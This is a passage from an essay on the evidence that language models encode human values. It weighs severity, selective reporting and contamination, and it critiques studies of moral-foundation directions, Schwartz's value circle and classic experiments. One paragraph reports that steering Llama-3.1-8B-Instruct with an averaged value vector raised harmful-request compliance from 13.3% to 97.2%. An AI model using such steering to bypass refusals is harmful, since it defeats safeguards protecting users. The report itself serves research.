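A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two models fit equally well. A defender of Centaur could also argue that the other models happen to work as people do. Da Pelo and colleagues reject this because they consider those models' structure too unlike human cognition. But even if the defender were right, Centaur's fit on this task would be poor evidence that training on human choices had given it something the others lacked.

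The same difficulty can arise within a single experiment. *Representation Without Control* (2026) concerns the realization effect, in which people take less risk after a loss they have cashed in than after one that exists only on paper. Psychologists explain it by the mental accounts people keep of gains and losses. In a text prompt, however, the two conditions differ only in wording, so a model could reproduce the effect by reacting to the wording, without any mental accounts.

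### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo sets a stricter standard for evidence, called severity. Data support a hypothesis only if they fit it and would very probably have fitted it less well if it were false. In the table above, a wrong model would fail the first test 80% of the time but the last one only 10% of the time, so passing the last one gives the model little support. Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) uses the phrase "bad evidence, no test" for results from a method that is practically guaranteed to find agreement whether or not the claim is true.

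Severity concerns how well researchers have tested a claim, which is different from how probable the claim is. Long before 2012, physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed, but they didn't consider its existence well tested until around that year.

One of Mayo's examples comes from cancer research at Duke University, where Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins claimed to predict which chemotherapy would work for which patient. Researchers normally check such a model on patients whose data they didn't use to build it. A whistleblower later revealed that the team had removed over half of the original samples, keeping only those that fitted the model best. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, kept the patients used to build the model separate from those used to test it, the predictions were no better than chance. By then, patients had signed up for clinical trials based on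 the model.

Selective reporting could make recovered findings look like stronger evidence than they are. Suppose a wrong model has a 20% chance of reproducing any given finding. If a team tests three findings and recovers all three, the odds that the model is right rise by a factor of 107. But if the team tests thirty and publishes three successes, the odds should rise by a factor of only about 1.05, because a wrong model would reproduce at least three of the thirty about 96% of the time.

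Mayo uses this kind of problem to argue against relying on likelihood ratios alone, because the ratio for the three published findings is the same whether or not the team tried twenty-seven others. A defender of likelihood ratios can answer that the evidence is "this team found three successes to publish", which has a ratio of 1.05. This seems right, but readers can calculate that ratio only if they know about the other twenty-seven attempts. On either view, a study deserves more trust if it reports every finding it tried rather than a selection.

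### Predicting a result and accommodating it

Psychologists had published most of the findings in this literature before anyone tested a language model on them. Philosophers have long disputed whether such old results can support a new theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should carry no special weight with scientists.

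In *Theory-Confirmation and History*, Worrall (2006) argues that a finding can support a theory even if it was known before the theory was proposed. Astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein explained it, and it still strongly supported general relativity, because Einstein hadn't used it to build the theory. A finding doesn't provide this kind of support when someone adjusts a theory to fit it. Worrall's example is a creationist who explains fossils by saying that God put patterns resembling skeletons in the rocks when he created the world in 4004 BC. This version of creationism fits the fossil record perfectly, but the fossils are no reason to prefer it to Darwin's theory.

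Scientists also adjust theories for good reasons. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, so physicists work it out from an experiment. In Worrall's view, the experiment then supports that particular wavelength on the condition that light is a wave, but gives no new support to the idea that light is a wave. Similarly, fossils support the patterns-in-the-rocks version of creationism for anyone who already accepts creation in 4004 BC, but they give no one else a reason to accept it.

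Steele and Werndl think this rule is too strict, and give an example from research on humidity. Climate scientists compared a model that included human and natural influences on the climate with one that included only natural influences. They used observations from 1973 to 2003 to estimate how strong each influence was. The natural-only model could not fit these observations well at any strength, which supported the model with human influences. The scientists had used the same data to adjust a model and to confirm it, which Steele and Werndl consider acceptable in principle. On the Bayesian view, a general model gains support if its possible settings, weighted by their plausibility, made the data more likely than the rival's did, and a model that could have fitted almost any data gains little.

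With language models, one thing researchers can adjust is the prompt. In Wong and Maier's pilot, for example, adding personas made the models agree with people far more often. If a researcher keeps rewriting a prompt until a model's moral ratings match people's, the match supports that prompt over others. By Worrall's rule, it gives no support to the assumption that the model represents human values. By Steele and Werndl's argument, it could give some support, provided that models without such representations would fail to match under any reasonable prompt. If almost any model can produce the match with enough rewriting, the match gives the assumption little or no support on either view.

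Training is harder to judge than prompting. It sets billions of numbers in the model using text that may include the findings in question, so even the developers may not know whether a particular result was used to build the model. Researchers can partly measure this.

### When recoveries add up

Recovered findings can still add up to strong evidence. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people state the same sequence of 100 coin flips. One has already watched the first 99 flips and guesses only the last. The other states the whole sequence in advance and then gets the first 99 right. We would trust the second person's prediction of the 100th flip far more. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so a reliable method would be a better explanation than luck, even if we had thought it extremely unlikely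 that anyone could predict coin flips.

Precise findings are harder to match by luck than vague ones. Ten values can be arranged in a ring in 181,440 distinct ways (counting rotations and mirror images as the same), so a method that recovered the exact order would almost certainly not have done so by chance. But chance is seldom the most important alternative explanation. If ordinary word use would also lead to the correct order, then the order supports that explanation as well as the one being tested. Worrall says that evidence two theories explain equally well does not help us choose between them. The most useful findings are those for which the serious rival explanations predict *different* results.

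Hoq and Weninger's experiment with credibility labels on headlines shows how a more precise comparison can separate models. Every model got the direction of the human effect right, so the size was much more informative. GPT-5.2's effect was close to the human figure, while Llama 3.2's was far larger. A model that had learned only that labels affect belief could easily have got the direction right, but it would have been less likely to get the size right.

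Variety matters as well, because findings from very different areas are less likely to share a cause. The philosopher Mario Alai, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, gives most weight to results that are improbable in advance and unlike the data used to build the theory. In the earlier example, three independent recoveries that a wrong model would manage only 20% of the time raise confidence from 0.5 to 0.99. If a wrong model would manage each recovery 90% of the time, the same increase would take about 86 independent recoveries.

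Even a strong set of recoveries may not justify trust on questions quite unlike the ones tested. Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers vary a lot in how far they generalize from a match between simulated and human results. Some generalize only to small variations, such as a game with a different number of rounds, while Centaur's developers claim that it can simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be written in ordinary language. Hullman and colleagues argue that, even under optimistic conditions, matches in some settings cannot rule out systematic errors in others. They are more comfortable using simulated results to choose the next study to run on people, since that study can expose the model's mistakes.

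## When is the recovery built into the method?

Suppose a researcher collects posts about cooking, football, tax, gardening and astronomy, and computes one direction in a model's internal activity for each topic. The five directions will almost certainly pick out new posts on the same topics, because language models can tell such topics apart. This wouldn't show that human interests come in exactly five kinds, because the researcher chose the number five and the experiment couldn't have produced a different one.

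The argument from recovery assumes that the result was not built into the method, but this can happen in at least four ways. Researchers may supply the categories in advance, as in this example. The people or models that label the data may apply the theory as they label. The wording of the test items may lead anyone who understands them to produce the expected pattern. Or researchers may try many layers or settings and report the one that fits best. Each of these raises the chance that a model with quite different values would pass the test, and so makes a recovery weaker evidence.

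### Five directions from labelled vignettes

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* is a good test case because it reports many checks in detail. It covers seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each before and after the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, for 14 models in all. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind today's leading systems.

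The team started from a standard set of 130 short vignettes, similar to those in Kirgis's study. They had GPT-5 mini write more until each foundation had a little over 200, with about as many for a control category, breaches of social convention. Human experts reviewed the new vignettes and their labels. For each foundation *f*, the team recorded the model's activity at the end of every vignette and computed

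*v*(*f*) = (average activity over the vignettes for *f*) − (average activity over the social-convention vignettes)

To score a new text, they measured how far its activity points along *v*(*f*).

The theory supplied the five categories, and the instructions to GPT-5 mini made them more distinct than they are in real life. The prompt for emotional harm, for example, ruled out "authority roles, or in-group/out-group dynamics". This excludes cases such as a manager mocking an employee for being disloyal to the team, which involves care, authority and loyalty at once. Excluding mixed vignettes is reasonable because they would be hard to label, but it means the foundations were already well separated before any of the 14 models read the vignettes.

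Arithmetic also guarantees some separation on the vignettes themselves. The gap between two groups' average scores equals the length of the difference between their average activities, which is above zero unless the averages are identical. Even meaningless labels produce a gap. If someone splits 400 vignettes at random into two groups of 200, and the model's activity varies equally and independently in 100 directions, the groups' average scores will be about one standard deviation apart (√(2 × 100 ÷ 200) = 1). A fair test needs new text, where this gap would disappear.

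### The test on Reddit posts

The team tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had already labelled by moral foundation. They kept only posts with a single, confident label and gave the models only the text. This is a real test because the posts don't share the vignettes' fixed, one-sentence style ("You see a girl laughing at..."). A direction that had captured only that style would probably have failed.

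*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports how far the labelled posts' scores lay from those of a baseline group, for each of the five foundations in each of the seven models before assistant training. This distance is the average amount one set of scores would have to move to match the other, divided by the spread within the groups. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 across the 35 combinations of model and foundation.

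These figures are easier to judge as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen labelled post scores higher than a randomly chosen baseline post. Guessing gives 0.5. All 35 combinations were above 0.55, with a median of 0.56 for loyalty, the weakest foundation, and 0.61 for authority, the strongest. The best model averaged 0.66. The directions carry some information about the labels, but they don't seem to be "highly separable linear axes".

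The comparison with a baseline also can't show that the model has five separate directions. A single direction for "this is a moral matter" would separate all five kinds of post from the baseline and pass all five tests. The team did rule out a single direction for negative language, because the loyalty vignettes used more positive words on average than the social-convention ones. But positive words can describe a serious wrong, so this check doesn't rule out a general direction for how wrong an act is.

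Comparing the foundations with one another is more informative, and the team did this in an appendix. Sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models, and care was fairly distinct too, which counts against a single moral axis. But loyalty and authority were close in every model, with separations of only 0.06 to 0.27. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory groups it with care. Overall, the foundations formed roughly three groups: care, sanctity, and a cluster of fairness, loyalty and authority.

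This part of the study left the most room for results that didn't match the theory, and the method found neither five well-separated foundations nor the expected split between individualizing and binding ones. The paper nevertheless treats the separations from the baseline as support for the view that human morality has several distinct dimensions, while warning that the mismatched clusters are not evidence for or against Moral Foundations Theory. Guest and Martin's complaint about unequal treatment of successes and failures seems to apply here, because if the arrangement of concepts inside a model can support a theory about people, it should also be able to count against one.

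### Choosing the best layer

Each of these separations comes from the layer where it was largest. The 14 models have from about 30 to 80 layers, and the team considered only layers where the labelled posts scored higher than the baseline, as they should. In the two Llama models before assistant training, this filter excluded 33% and 25% of layers because their directions pointed the wrong way. Guessing would give about 50%. After assistant training the figures fell to 4% and 3%, so the filtering is a much smaller problem for those versions.

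Choosing the best layer might inflate a result. With 500 posts in each group, a useless direction would typically produce a separation of about 0.06, positive or negative, by chance. The best of 30 independent layers would show about 0.13, not far below the smallest separation in the study. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true inflation is probably smaller, and it can't explain a separation of 0.71.

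Larger samples would reduce the error from the choice of layer, and researchers can deal with it quite easily by choosing the layer on half the posts and reporting the result on the other half. They need a separate control for arbitrary directions, which might separate posts about sanctity from other posts a little at any sample size, because the two groups probably differ in subject, length and the forum they came from.

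### Steering and the linearity filter

The team also tested whether steering with these directions changes the models' answers. They steered each model at seven strengths, from −20% to +20% of the activity's usual size, and gave the model the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They scored each item as the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gave to each option:

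item score = 1 × *p*(1) + 2 × *p*(2) + 3 × *p*(3) + 4 × *p*(4) + 5 × *p*(5)

A result passed if a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation in the seven scores, the slope was statistically significant, and more of the direction meant a higher score for that foundation. Sixty-eight of the 70 combinations of model and foundation passed.

The 68 cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same filter was used to choose the layers. The team tried every layer and took the steepest slope among those that passed, so the figure means that *at least one* layer passed in each of those cases. A straight line is also easier to get than it sounds, because the model's probabilities change smoothly as the added vector grows, and a smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch. A random direction might therefore pass at some layer quite often. The study didn't test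 steering with random directions, so we don't know how often.

The main steering results also cover only the matching score, such as the care score when steering with the care direction. We would want to know whether the loyalty score stayed the same, because a direction that made a model agree more with questionnaire statements in general could raise all five scores, and each increase would count as a success.

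Value research has found general directions of this sort. Han and colleagues subtracted each unprompted value vector from its prompted counterpart and found that the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. Adding the average of these differences to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, alongside prompts that encouraged compliance, raised the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 13.3% to 97.2%. The vectors for benevolence, power and the other values evidently also encoded a tendency to comply with instructions that is unrelated to any particular value.

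### Labellers who know the theory

To see what made up the five directions, the team used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many smaller features that are often easier to interpret. They picked the features most closely aligned with each direction and gave GPT-5.1 examples of text that activated them, along with definitions of the five foundations. They asked GPT-5.1 to describe each feature neutrally and assign it a foundation only if the evidence was strong. Human reviewers then corrected about 8% of the interpretations.

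Even with these precautions, some labels look strained. GPT-5.1 assigned a feature for descriptions of low-calorie, nutritious food to care, and one for polite, expert-style answers to authority. It assigned no feature to loyalty with confidence, and it put a feature for commemorating achievements and battles, whose sample text concerned a war memorial, under care. A labeller given five moral categories will tend to use them even where they fit poorly. The Reddit labels are less open to this objection because people applied them, but those people were also sorting posts by the theory's own categories.

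### Shuffled labels and rival taxonomies

A shuffled-label control would help separate the models' contribution from the method's. A researcher would assign the vignettes' labels at random and repeat everything else, including the choice of layer, a few hundred times. The shuffled runs would show how much separation comes from having thousands of dimensions and dozens of layers to choose from. The real labels should produce more separation than nearly all the shuffled ones. The foundations would probably pass this test, at least in the models with larger separations.

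A rival-taxonomy control is harder to pass. The researcher sorts the same material by a different scheme and checks whether the foundations do any better. One serious rival is the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that moral judgments are based largely on perceived harm. A scheme with no moral content would also be worth trying. The instructions for the emotional-harm vignettes called for ten everyday settings, such as public transport and workplaces, so a researcher could compute a direction for each setting. If "on the bus" and "at work" separate as clearly as care and loyalty do, then separation isn't evidence that a category has a special place in morality.

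*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports neither control in its main text or appendices. Its only random baseline is for how closely the sparse features align with the moral directions. The team acknowledges that it doesn't know how its results map onto alternatives such as dyadic morality. For now, the study shows that these models carry some information about distinctions people draw when they apply Moral Foundations Theory, but not that the models divide morality into five parts without being asked to.

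### Transfer to Schwartz's questionnaire

The most interesting evidence that the directions capture more than their labels comes from a test using a different theory. The team computed a direction from the authority vignettes to the care vignettes and tested whether steering along it changed the models' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire. Steering should raise the scores for universalism and benevolence and lower those for tradition and conformity. The team also checked the two broader groups that contain these values, self-transcendence and conservation.

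Across the 14 models, 64 of the 84 changes (76%) went in the right direction. The changes are not independent, because a broader group's score is partly an average of scores already counted, and the values tend to move together. Eight models got all six changes right, two got five, and four got three or fewer. If each model had an even chance of getting most of its changes right, ten or more of the 14 would do so about 9% of the time. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, especially since several models come from the same family.

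Political views were the exception. Steering towards care should have made the models describe themselves as more liberal, but it did so in only four of the 14. The team nevertheless report in the main text that steering recovered the known link between binding foundations and conservatism. They suggest that a single question is noisy and that assistant training discourages models from stating political views. Both explanations are plausible, but the prediction also failed in four of the seven models without assistant training.

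Shared vocabulary may be a simpler explanation for why answers to the values items moved and answers to the political question didn't. One of Schwartz's benevolence items describes a person who wants to care for the well-being of others, and one of the conformity items concerns people doing what they are told. A direction built from vignettes about cruelty and disobedience could affect answers to these items because the wording overlaps. The words "liberal" and "conservative" don't overlap with the vignettes in this way. One political question is too little evidence to settle this, but wording can have a surprisingly large effect.

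### How much does wording predict?

Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, tested how much of a survey's results we could know before anyone answers it. They took established surveys on leadership, motivation and outcomes at work, and used text-analysis programs to measure how similar each pair of items was in meaning. They then used these similarities to predict how real people's answers would correlate, roughly as follows:

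correlation between answers to items *i* and *j* ≈ *a* + *b* × (similarity in meaning between *i* and *j*)

Similarity in meaning explained 60% to 86% of the variation in the response patterns, except on a personality test, where it explained much less. The idea that people answer items similarly because the items have similar meanings became known as the semantic theory of survey response. For example, people who agree that their manager inspires them will tend to agree that their manager motivates them, because the two statements mean nearly the same thing. The correlation therefore reflects what the English words mean as much as how people are managed.

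Schwartz's questionnaire was not among these surveys, and the poor result on the personality test shows that wording doesn't explain everything. Even a strong effect of wording wouldn't refute Schwartz's theory that some goals are compatible and others conflict, because we should expect language to reflect those relationships. But the result is a serious problem for language models, which have learned in great detail which statements resemble each other. A model could produce much of the expected pattern from the meaning of the items without having any values.

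### Where does Schwartz's circle come from?

The same question applies to the circle that Han and colleagues found among their ten value axes. Two dimensions capture 72.5% of the variation in these axes, compared with a little over 22% if the axes were unrelated. The axes clearly have some structure, but any two strong contrasts could produce a figure like that. The evidence for a circle is the fit to Schwartz's arrangement, and the R² of about 0.6 to 0.7 was for only four broad groups.

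If we scatter four points at random and then rotate, reflect and rescale them to match the corners of a square as closely as possible, the average R² is 0.5. When we fit ten random points to ten points spaced evenly around a circle, it drops to about 0.17. If each broad group counts as one point, then an R² of 0.6 to 0.7 is not far above chance. The result for the ten separate values, which beat random baselines, is better evidence that the arrangement is not due to chance.

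The circle may still have come from the labels. The labeller was GPT-4o mini, which was given a definition of each value and told to act as an expert in Schwartz's theory. Its labels determined which answers counted as expressing each value, and so shaped every value vector. If the labeller marks exactly the same answers for benevolence and universalism, the two vectors will be identical. If it marks an answer for power exactly when it doesn't mark it for benevolence, those two vectors will be exact opposites. A circle in the labels can therefore produce a circle in the vectors, however the model arranges values internally.

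The prompts could also build the expected result into the method. When Han and colleagues told the model to prioritise a value, they also gave it a definition. The definitions of benevolence and universalism, which are neighbours on the circle, both mention people's "welfare". The team checked the labels against three human annotators on 300 items and found 91.5% agreement. This shows that GPT-4o mini applied the definitions sensibly, but the labels would still overlap where the definitions do.

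The axes for the difference between prompted and unprompted answers are only a partial negative control. They came from the same values and labels and showed no circle, so the analysis doesn't find a circle in everything. But the same labeller judged both sets of answers, so any structure it added would appear mainly in what the two vectors share and would largely cancel out in their difference. We would therefore expect no circle in these axes whether the circle found elsewhere came from the model or from the labeller.

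### A circle in a labeller's ratings

A study of human conversations shows that a language model's labels can form Schwartz's circle. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) built a system that shows people which values they express with different friends, relatives and colleagues. Eighteen volunteers supplied 79 chat logs, which the system divided into 5,869 conversations. For each conversation, Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model from 2025, rated the volunteer from 1 to 5 on each of Schwartz's ten values or marked the value as absent.

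The ratings followed the circle closely. After adjustment for differences between participants, the average correlation was 0.26 for neighbouring values, fell to 0.09, 0.03 and −0.10 as the values got further apart, and reached −0.17 for opposites. Koo and colleagues treat this as a check that the ratings behave as the theory predicts, and they note that the system rated the values independently.

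The prompt described Gemma as "a psychology assistant specialized in Schwartz's Theory", supplied all ten value definitions and requested all ten ratings in one reply. A labeller that has just rated someone high on stimulation may then rate them low on conformity because the two values conflict in Schwartz's theory. The circular pattern in the ratings could therefore come from the conversations, from Gemma applying the theory, or from both. Asking about one value at a time, in separate requests that never mention Schwartz, would help distinguish these explanations.

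Koo and colleagues didn't have human annotators check the ratings, because they didn't want to show strangers private messages. Instead, before seeing any results, participants answered questions such as whether they showed more achievement towards one person than another. Excluding neutral answers, participants agreed with the system about the direction of the difference 71.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The questions covered both large and fairly small differences, but only statistically significant ones, so the figure may not hold for the most subtle differences. This check still supports the individual ratings much better than the circle does, because the theory couldn't have fixed the result in advance and participants could easily have disagreed.

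### Letting the categories come from the data

Researchers can avoid supplying the categories by using the psycho-lexical approach, an older idea from psychology. They start from the words a language has for describing people, collect ratings on those words, and derive the categories by using statistics to see which words go together. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to language models.

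They began with a large collection of model-written text. One language model extracted the statements that seemed to express a value, a second named the values behind them, and a filter removed near-duplicates. They then gave each of 33 models 21 prompts about which values to hold, and had a language model score the 693 model-prompt pairs, treated as "subjects", on every value. A principal component analysis, which groups values that rise and fall together, gave five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

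Risk-taking fell opposite rule-following on a circle, much as openness to change lies opposite conservation in Schwartz's theory, although the analysis did not reproduce Schwartz's ten values or the five moral foundations. This partial recovery is small, but it may be stronger evidence than a closer match from a method that started with Schwartz's categories, because the analysis could have produced something else.

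The approach still has presuppositions. The prompts created some of the differences between subjects, so the factors may partly describe how models behave when told to play different characters. Language models did all the extracting, naming and scoring, and wording can affect them too, so it isn't surprising that equity and equality ended up in the same factor. Ye and colleagues also removed some values to make the factors clearer, which is another case of choosing what fits.

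Ye and colleagues tested their five factors against Schwartz's values using confirmatory factor analysis, which measures how well a proposed grouping accounts for the correlations in the data. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90, the five factors scored 0.68, Schwartz's four broad groups 0.56 and his ten values 0.23. On a common measure of error, Schwartz's groupings did slightly better. The five factors had an advantage because they were derived from half of the measurements and tested on the other half, while Schwartz's values were tested by sorting the same items into his categories by similarity in meaning. Even so, none of the three groupings fits well by the usual standards.

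This doesn't contradict the circle that Han and colleagues found. They studied how value concepts are arranged inside a single model, while Ye and colleagues studied how models and prompts differ. A model could represent benevolence and universalism as neighbors even if models that score higher on one don't tend to score higher on the other. But much of the support for Schwartz's theory came from how values vary across people, and his ten values fit the closest equivalent data for models poorly.

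### Anchoring test items in human answers

*Value Portrait*, a 2025 test by some of the researchers behind the Han study, keeps Schwartz's categories but labels its items differently. Each of its 284 items pairs a real question that a user asked a chatbot with a possible reply. People rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and completed a standard values questionnaire. An item counts towards benevolence if people who score high on benevolence tend to identify with the reply, so neither an expert nor a language model has to decide what the reply expresses.

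This largely removes the problem of labellers who know the theory, and it weakens the effect of wording, since the replies weren't written to illustrate a value. But the ten categories still come from Schwartz, and the labels depend on people's answers to a values questionnaire. Separately, a model might identify with a reply for different reasons than a person would.

In one of their tests, Han and colleagues used *Value Portrait* and found that steering with a value vector raised the model's scores on items for that value. The vectors came from GPT-4o mini's labels, but their effects extend to items labelled in another way. The same items could provide a fairer test of the circle. If steering towards benevolence also raised scores on universalism items, left scores for more distant values roughly unchanged and lowered scores on power items, the pattern would be much harder to attribute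 to the labeller.

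## Has the model simply read the findings?

Even if a researcher avoids all these problems, recovering a finding can mean little, because the model may have learned it from its training text.

A model may have learned four different things from this text. The first is the items, which would let it recite Schwartz's questionnaire. The second is the scoring rules, such as which items count towards benevolence. The third is the published result, for example that benevolence and power are opposites on the circle. The fourth is the general pattern of how such experiments turn out, which would let it produce the expected effect even in a new experiment. A model could recite every item without having learned how people answer them, and it could draw the circle from the published result alone.

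### Items and scoring rules

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models' knowledge of four questionnaires: Schwartz's 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, the MFQ, and tests of the Big Five personality traits and of "dark" traits such as narcissism. Some of the same researchers wrote *Value Portrait*.

To test recall of the items, Han and colleagues gave each model only a questionnaire's name and an item number and asked for the exact wording. They scored how close each reply was in meaning to the real item by taking the cosine between vectors representing the two texts, much as Caliskan and colleagues did with single words. The average was 0.31. Short definitions of the traits the items measure scored 0.32, so the models' average need not indicate even partial recall. On Schwartz's questionnaire and the MFQ,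 the models' attempts were less similar to the real items (0.37 and 0.17) than the definitions were (0.41 and 0.30).

The task is harsh, since a model that had learned every item but not their order would do badly. GPT-5 still averaged 0.56 across the four questionnaires, which seems unlikely unless it had learned many of the items.

In another task, a psychology expert picked the most informative word in each item, and the models had to fill it in. They succeeded 39% of the time on average, and 57% of the time on Schwartz's questionnaire. GPT-5 scored 79% across all four. These figures are hard to interpret because some words are easy to guess. Many people who have never heard of Schwartz could complete "It is important to her to have a good ...". Han and colleagues acknowledge that they had no uncontaminated model for comparison.

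The models did best at matching items to the traits they measure. Han and colleagues scored this with F1, which is high when a model finds most of the items that belong to a trait and wrongly includes few others. The average was 0.94 out of 1, compared with about 0.1 for guessing among Schwartz's ten values. But the prompt listed the possible traits, and an item about whether someone suffered emotionally is fairly obviously about care. People who had never seen the questionnaires might also score well, so they would be a more useful comparison than random guessing.

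Finally, Han and colleagues gave the models an item, the trait it measures and a target score, and told them to choose the answer that would produce that score. The models missed the target by 0.45 points on average, compared with roughly 2 points for random answers, and GPT-5 missed by only 0.10. So a model could fake a profile if asked to. Most people could probably do the same, and the result doesn't show that models fake their answers when nobody asks.

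The evidence that a typical model in this study had memorised the items is therefore weak, though it is much stronger for GPT-5. The evidence that the models can tell what an item measures is strong. This ability may be the bigger problem, because researchers can get around memorisation by writing new items, but a model that understands English will usually see what those are about too.

### The published result

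None of these tasks shows whether a model has learned how people answered. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), which used language models to reanalyse data from published studies, tested for this kind of knowledge directly. The researchers gave the model a paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and asked for the effect size. They flagged the study as possibly contaminated if the answer was within 0.05 of the published Cohen's *d*. Their results were largely robust to this check.

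The check can produce both false positives and false negatives. If a model's guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one in ten would land that close by chance. The check would also usually miss a model that had memorized only the direction of an effect, even though the direction alone is enough to pass the usual test of replication.

Few researchers test models on material the models can't have seen. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with people. Only one of those studies compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with human predictions. This matters because researchers want to know how far to trust a model on questions nobody has asked people. Suppose a model agrees with people on 95% of the scenarios it has read about and 60% of those it hasn't. If 80 of a study's 100 scenarios are familiar to the model, the study will report 88% agreement,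 but the agreement to expect on new questions is 60%.

Hullman and colleagues describe one way around the problem. Researchers can define the set of scenarios they care about, such as every combination of a game's rules and stakes, and test a random sample of it. Familiar scenarios then appear in the sample about as often as in the full set, so they don't bias the estimate. This works only if researchers can list the set in advance, which rules out most moral questions someone might ask an AI system.

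Researchers have known about this risk since at least 2023, when Aher, Arriaga and Kalai reran classic experiments on early GPT models in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. One was Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter tells participants to give another person what they believe are increasingly severe electric shocks. In the original study, 26 of 40 participants continued to the end, compared with 75 of 100 simulated participants. Aher and colleagues thought the models had almost certainly read about the experiment, so they also wrote their own obedience scenario.

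They found that knowledge can also make a model less like people. When they asked simulated participants for obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium (660°C), the more advanced models mostly gave exactly the right answer, which very few real people could do.

If a model reproduces published findings that later failed to replicate, it may have learned the literature rather than how people behave. In Wong and Maier's pilot, the models rarely matched the human null results. Recall of the published findings could explain this, but so could the models' uniform answers.

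### Scenarios with a word changed

If a model's moral ratings depend on familiar wording, they should change too little when a small edit reverses a scenario's meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports a test of this on 30 scenarios from the 2023 study of GPT-3.5's moral ratings. In one, a person "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", and the new version changed "shame" to "shave". In another, a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to free rightfully convicted prisoners. The researchers randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four models.

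People changed their minds about the beard, from −2.94 to +0.48. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, hardly moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. It also rated the two prisoner campaigns almost equally good (3.86 and 3.81), while people's average fell from 2.60 to −1.35. The overall results were as follows:

| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
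|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

Part of the fall from .99 to .53 comes from the choice of scenarios. Every original scenario was clearly good or clearly bad, with no human average between −1.9 and +2.4. A rater who could only say "good" or "bad" would have correlated with these averages at about .99, so the models didn't need to remember anything to score that high. The human averages for the new versions were much closer together (their standard deviation was 1.3, compared with 2.9 for the originals), which makes a high correlation harder for any rater.

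The last column doesn't have this problem, and it is the better evidence. Rewording changed people's ratings more than five times as much as it changed GPT-4o-mini's. Despite its extra training on human choices, Centaur did little better than the Llama model it was based on.

Memory of the original scenarios is one explanation. The models may also have overlooked the changed word or treated it as a typing error, although the instructions warned that strange wording was deliberate. Some people may have done the same. Their average rating was +1.76 for someone who "helped a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection", which seems too high if they read the sentence carefully.

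All four models are old or build on old ones, so current systems may not make the same mistakes. Newer models don't seem to have much trouble with scenarios that are merely unfamiliar. In Dillion and colleagues' study, GPT-5 matched people almost as well on new scenarios as on older ones. But the new scenarios contained no familiar sentence that could mislead the model, so they don't test quite the same weakness.

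More recent work has found differences between models and people that their overall verdicts don't show. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), people and five models judged the motives and character of someone who made a disclosure. The models broadly reproduced the selected patterns in the outcomes. But they rated the disclosure as kinder and less hostile than people did, and in four of the five, ratings of competitive motives were less strongly linked to judgments of moral character than they were in people. A model that had learned only how such studies usually come out might produce this combination, but so might one that had learned a more positive view of human motives in training.

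### Naming the experiment

Varying what the model can recognise is another way to separate recall from a lasting tendency. In August 2026, researchers did this with several classic psychology experiments. In half the runs the prompt named the experiment, and in the other half it presented the same task as routine work. With each kind of prompt, they used both the textbook version of the task and a version with the same structure but invented details.

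One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which several actors give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of real participants go along with them. The invented version replaced the lines with strings of symbols. Another experiment was about framing: people tend to choose a safe option over a gamble when a description emphasises lives saved, and to prefer the gamble when it emphasises lives lost. The share choosing the safe option differs by about 50 percentage points between the two descriptions.

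The results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, were:

| Effect and content | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity, textbook version | 0% | 83% |
| Conformity, invented version | 0% | 39% |
| Framing, textbook version | 2 points | 62 points |
| Framing, invented version | 2 points | 79 points |

The model never gave in to the group unless the prompt named the experiment. When the experiment was named, the model sometimes stated the correct answer and then said it would follow the group anyway. A researcher who had run only that version would have reported a human-like tendency to conform.

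The framing results are the best evidence for a general script. If the model had been repeating a figure from the textbook experiment, the effect should have been weaker with invented details, but it was stronger. The model may have learned that framing experiments produce a large difference and supplied one. But each version used only one scenario, so the gap between 62 and 79 may not mean much.

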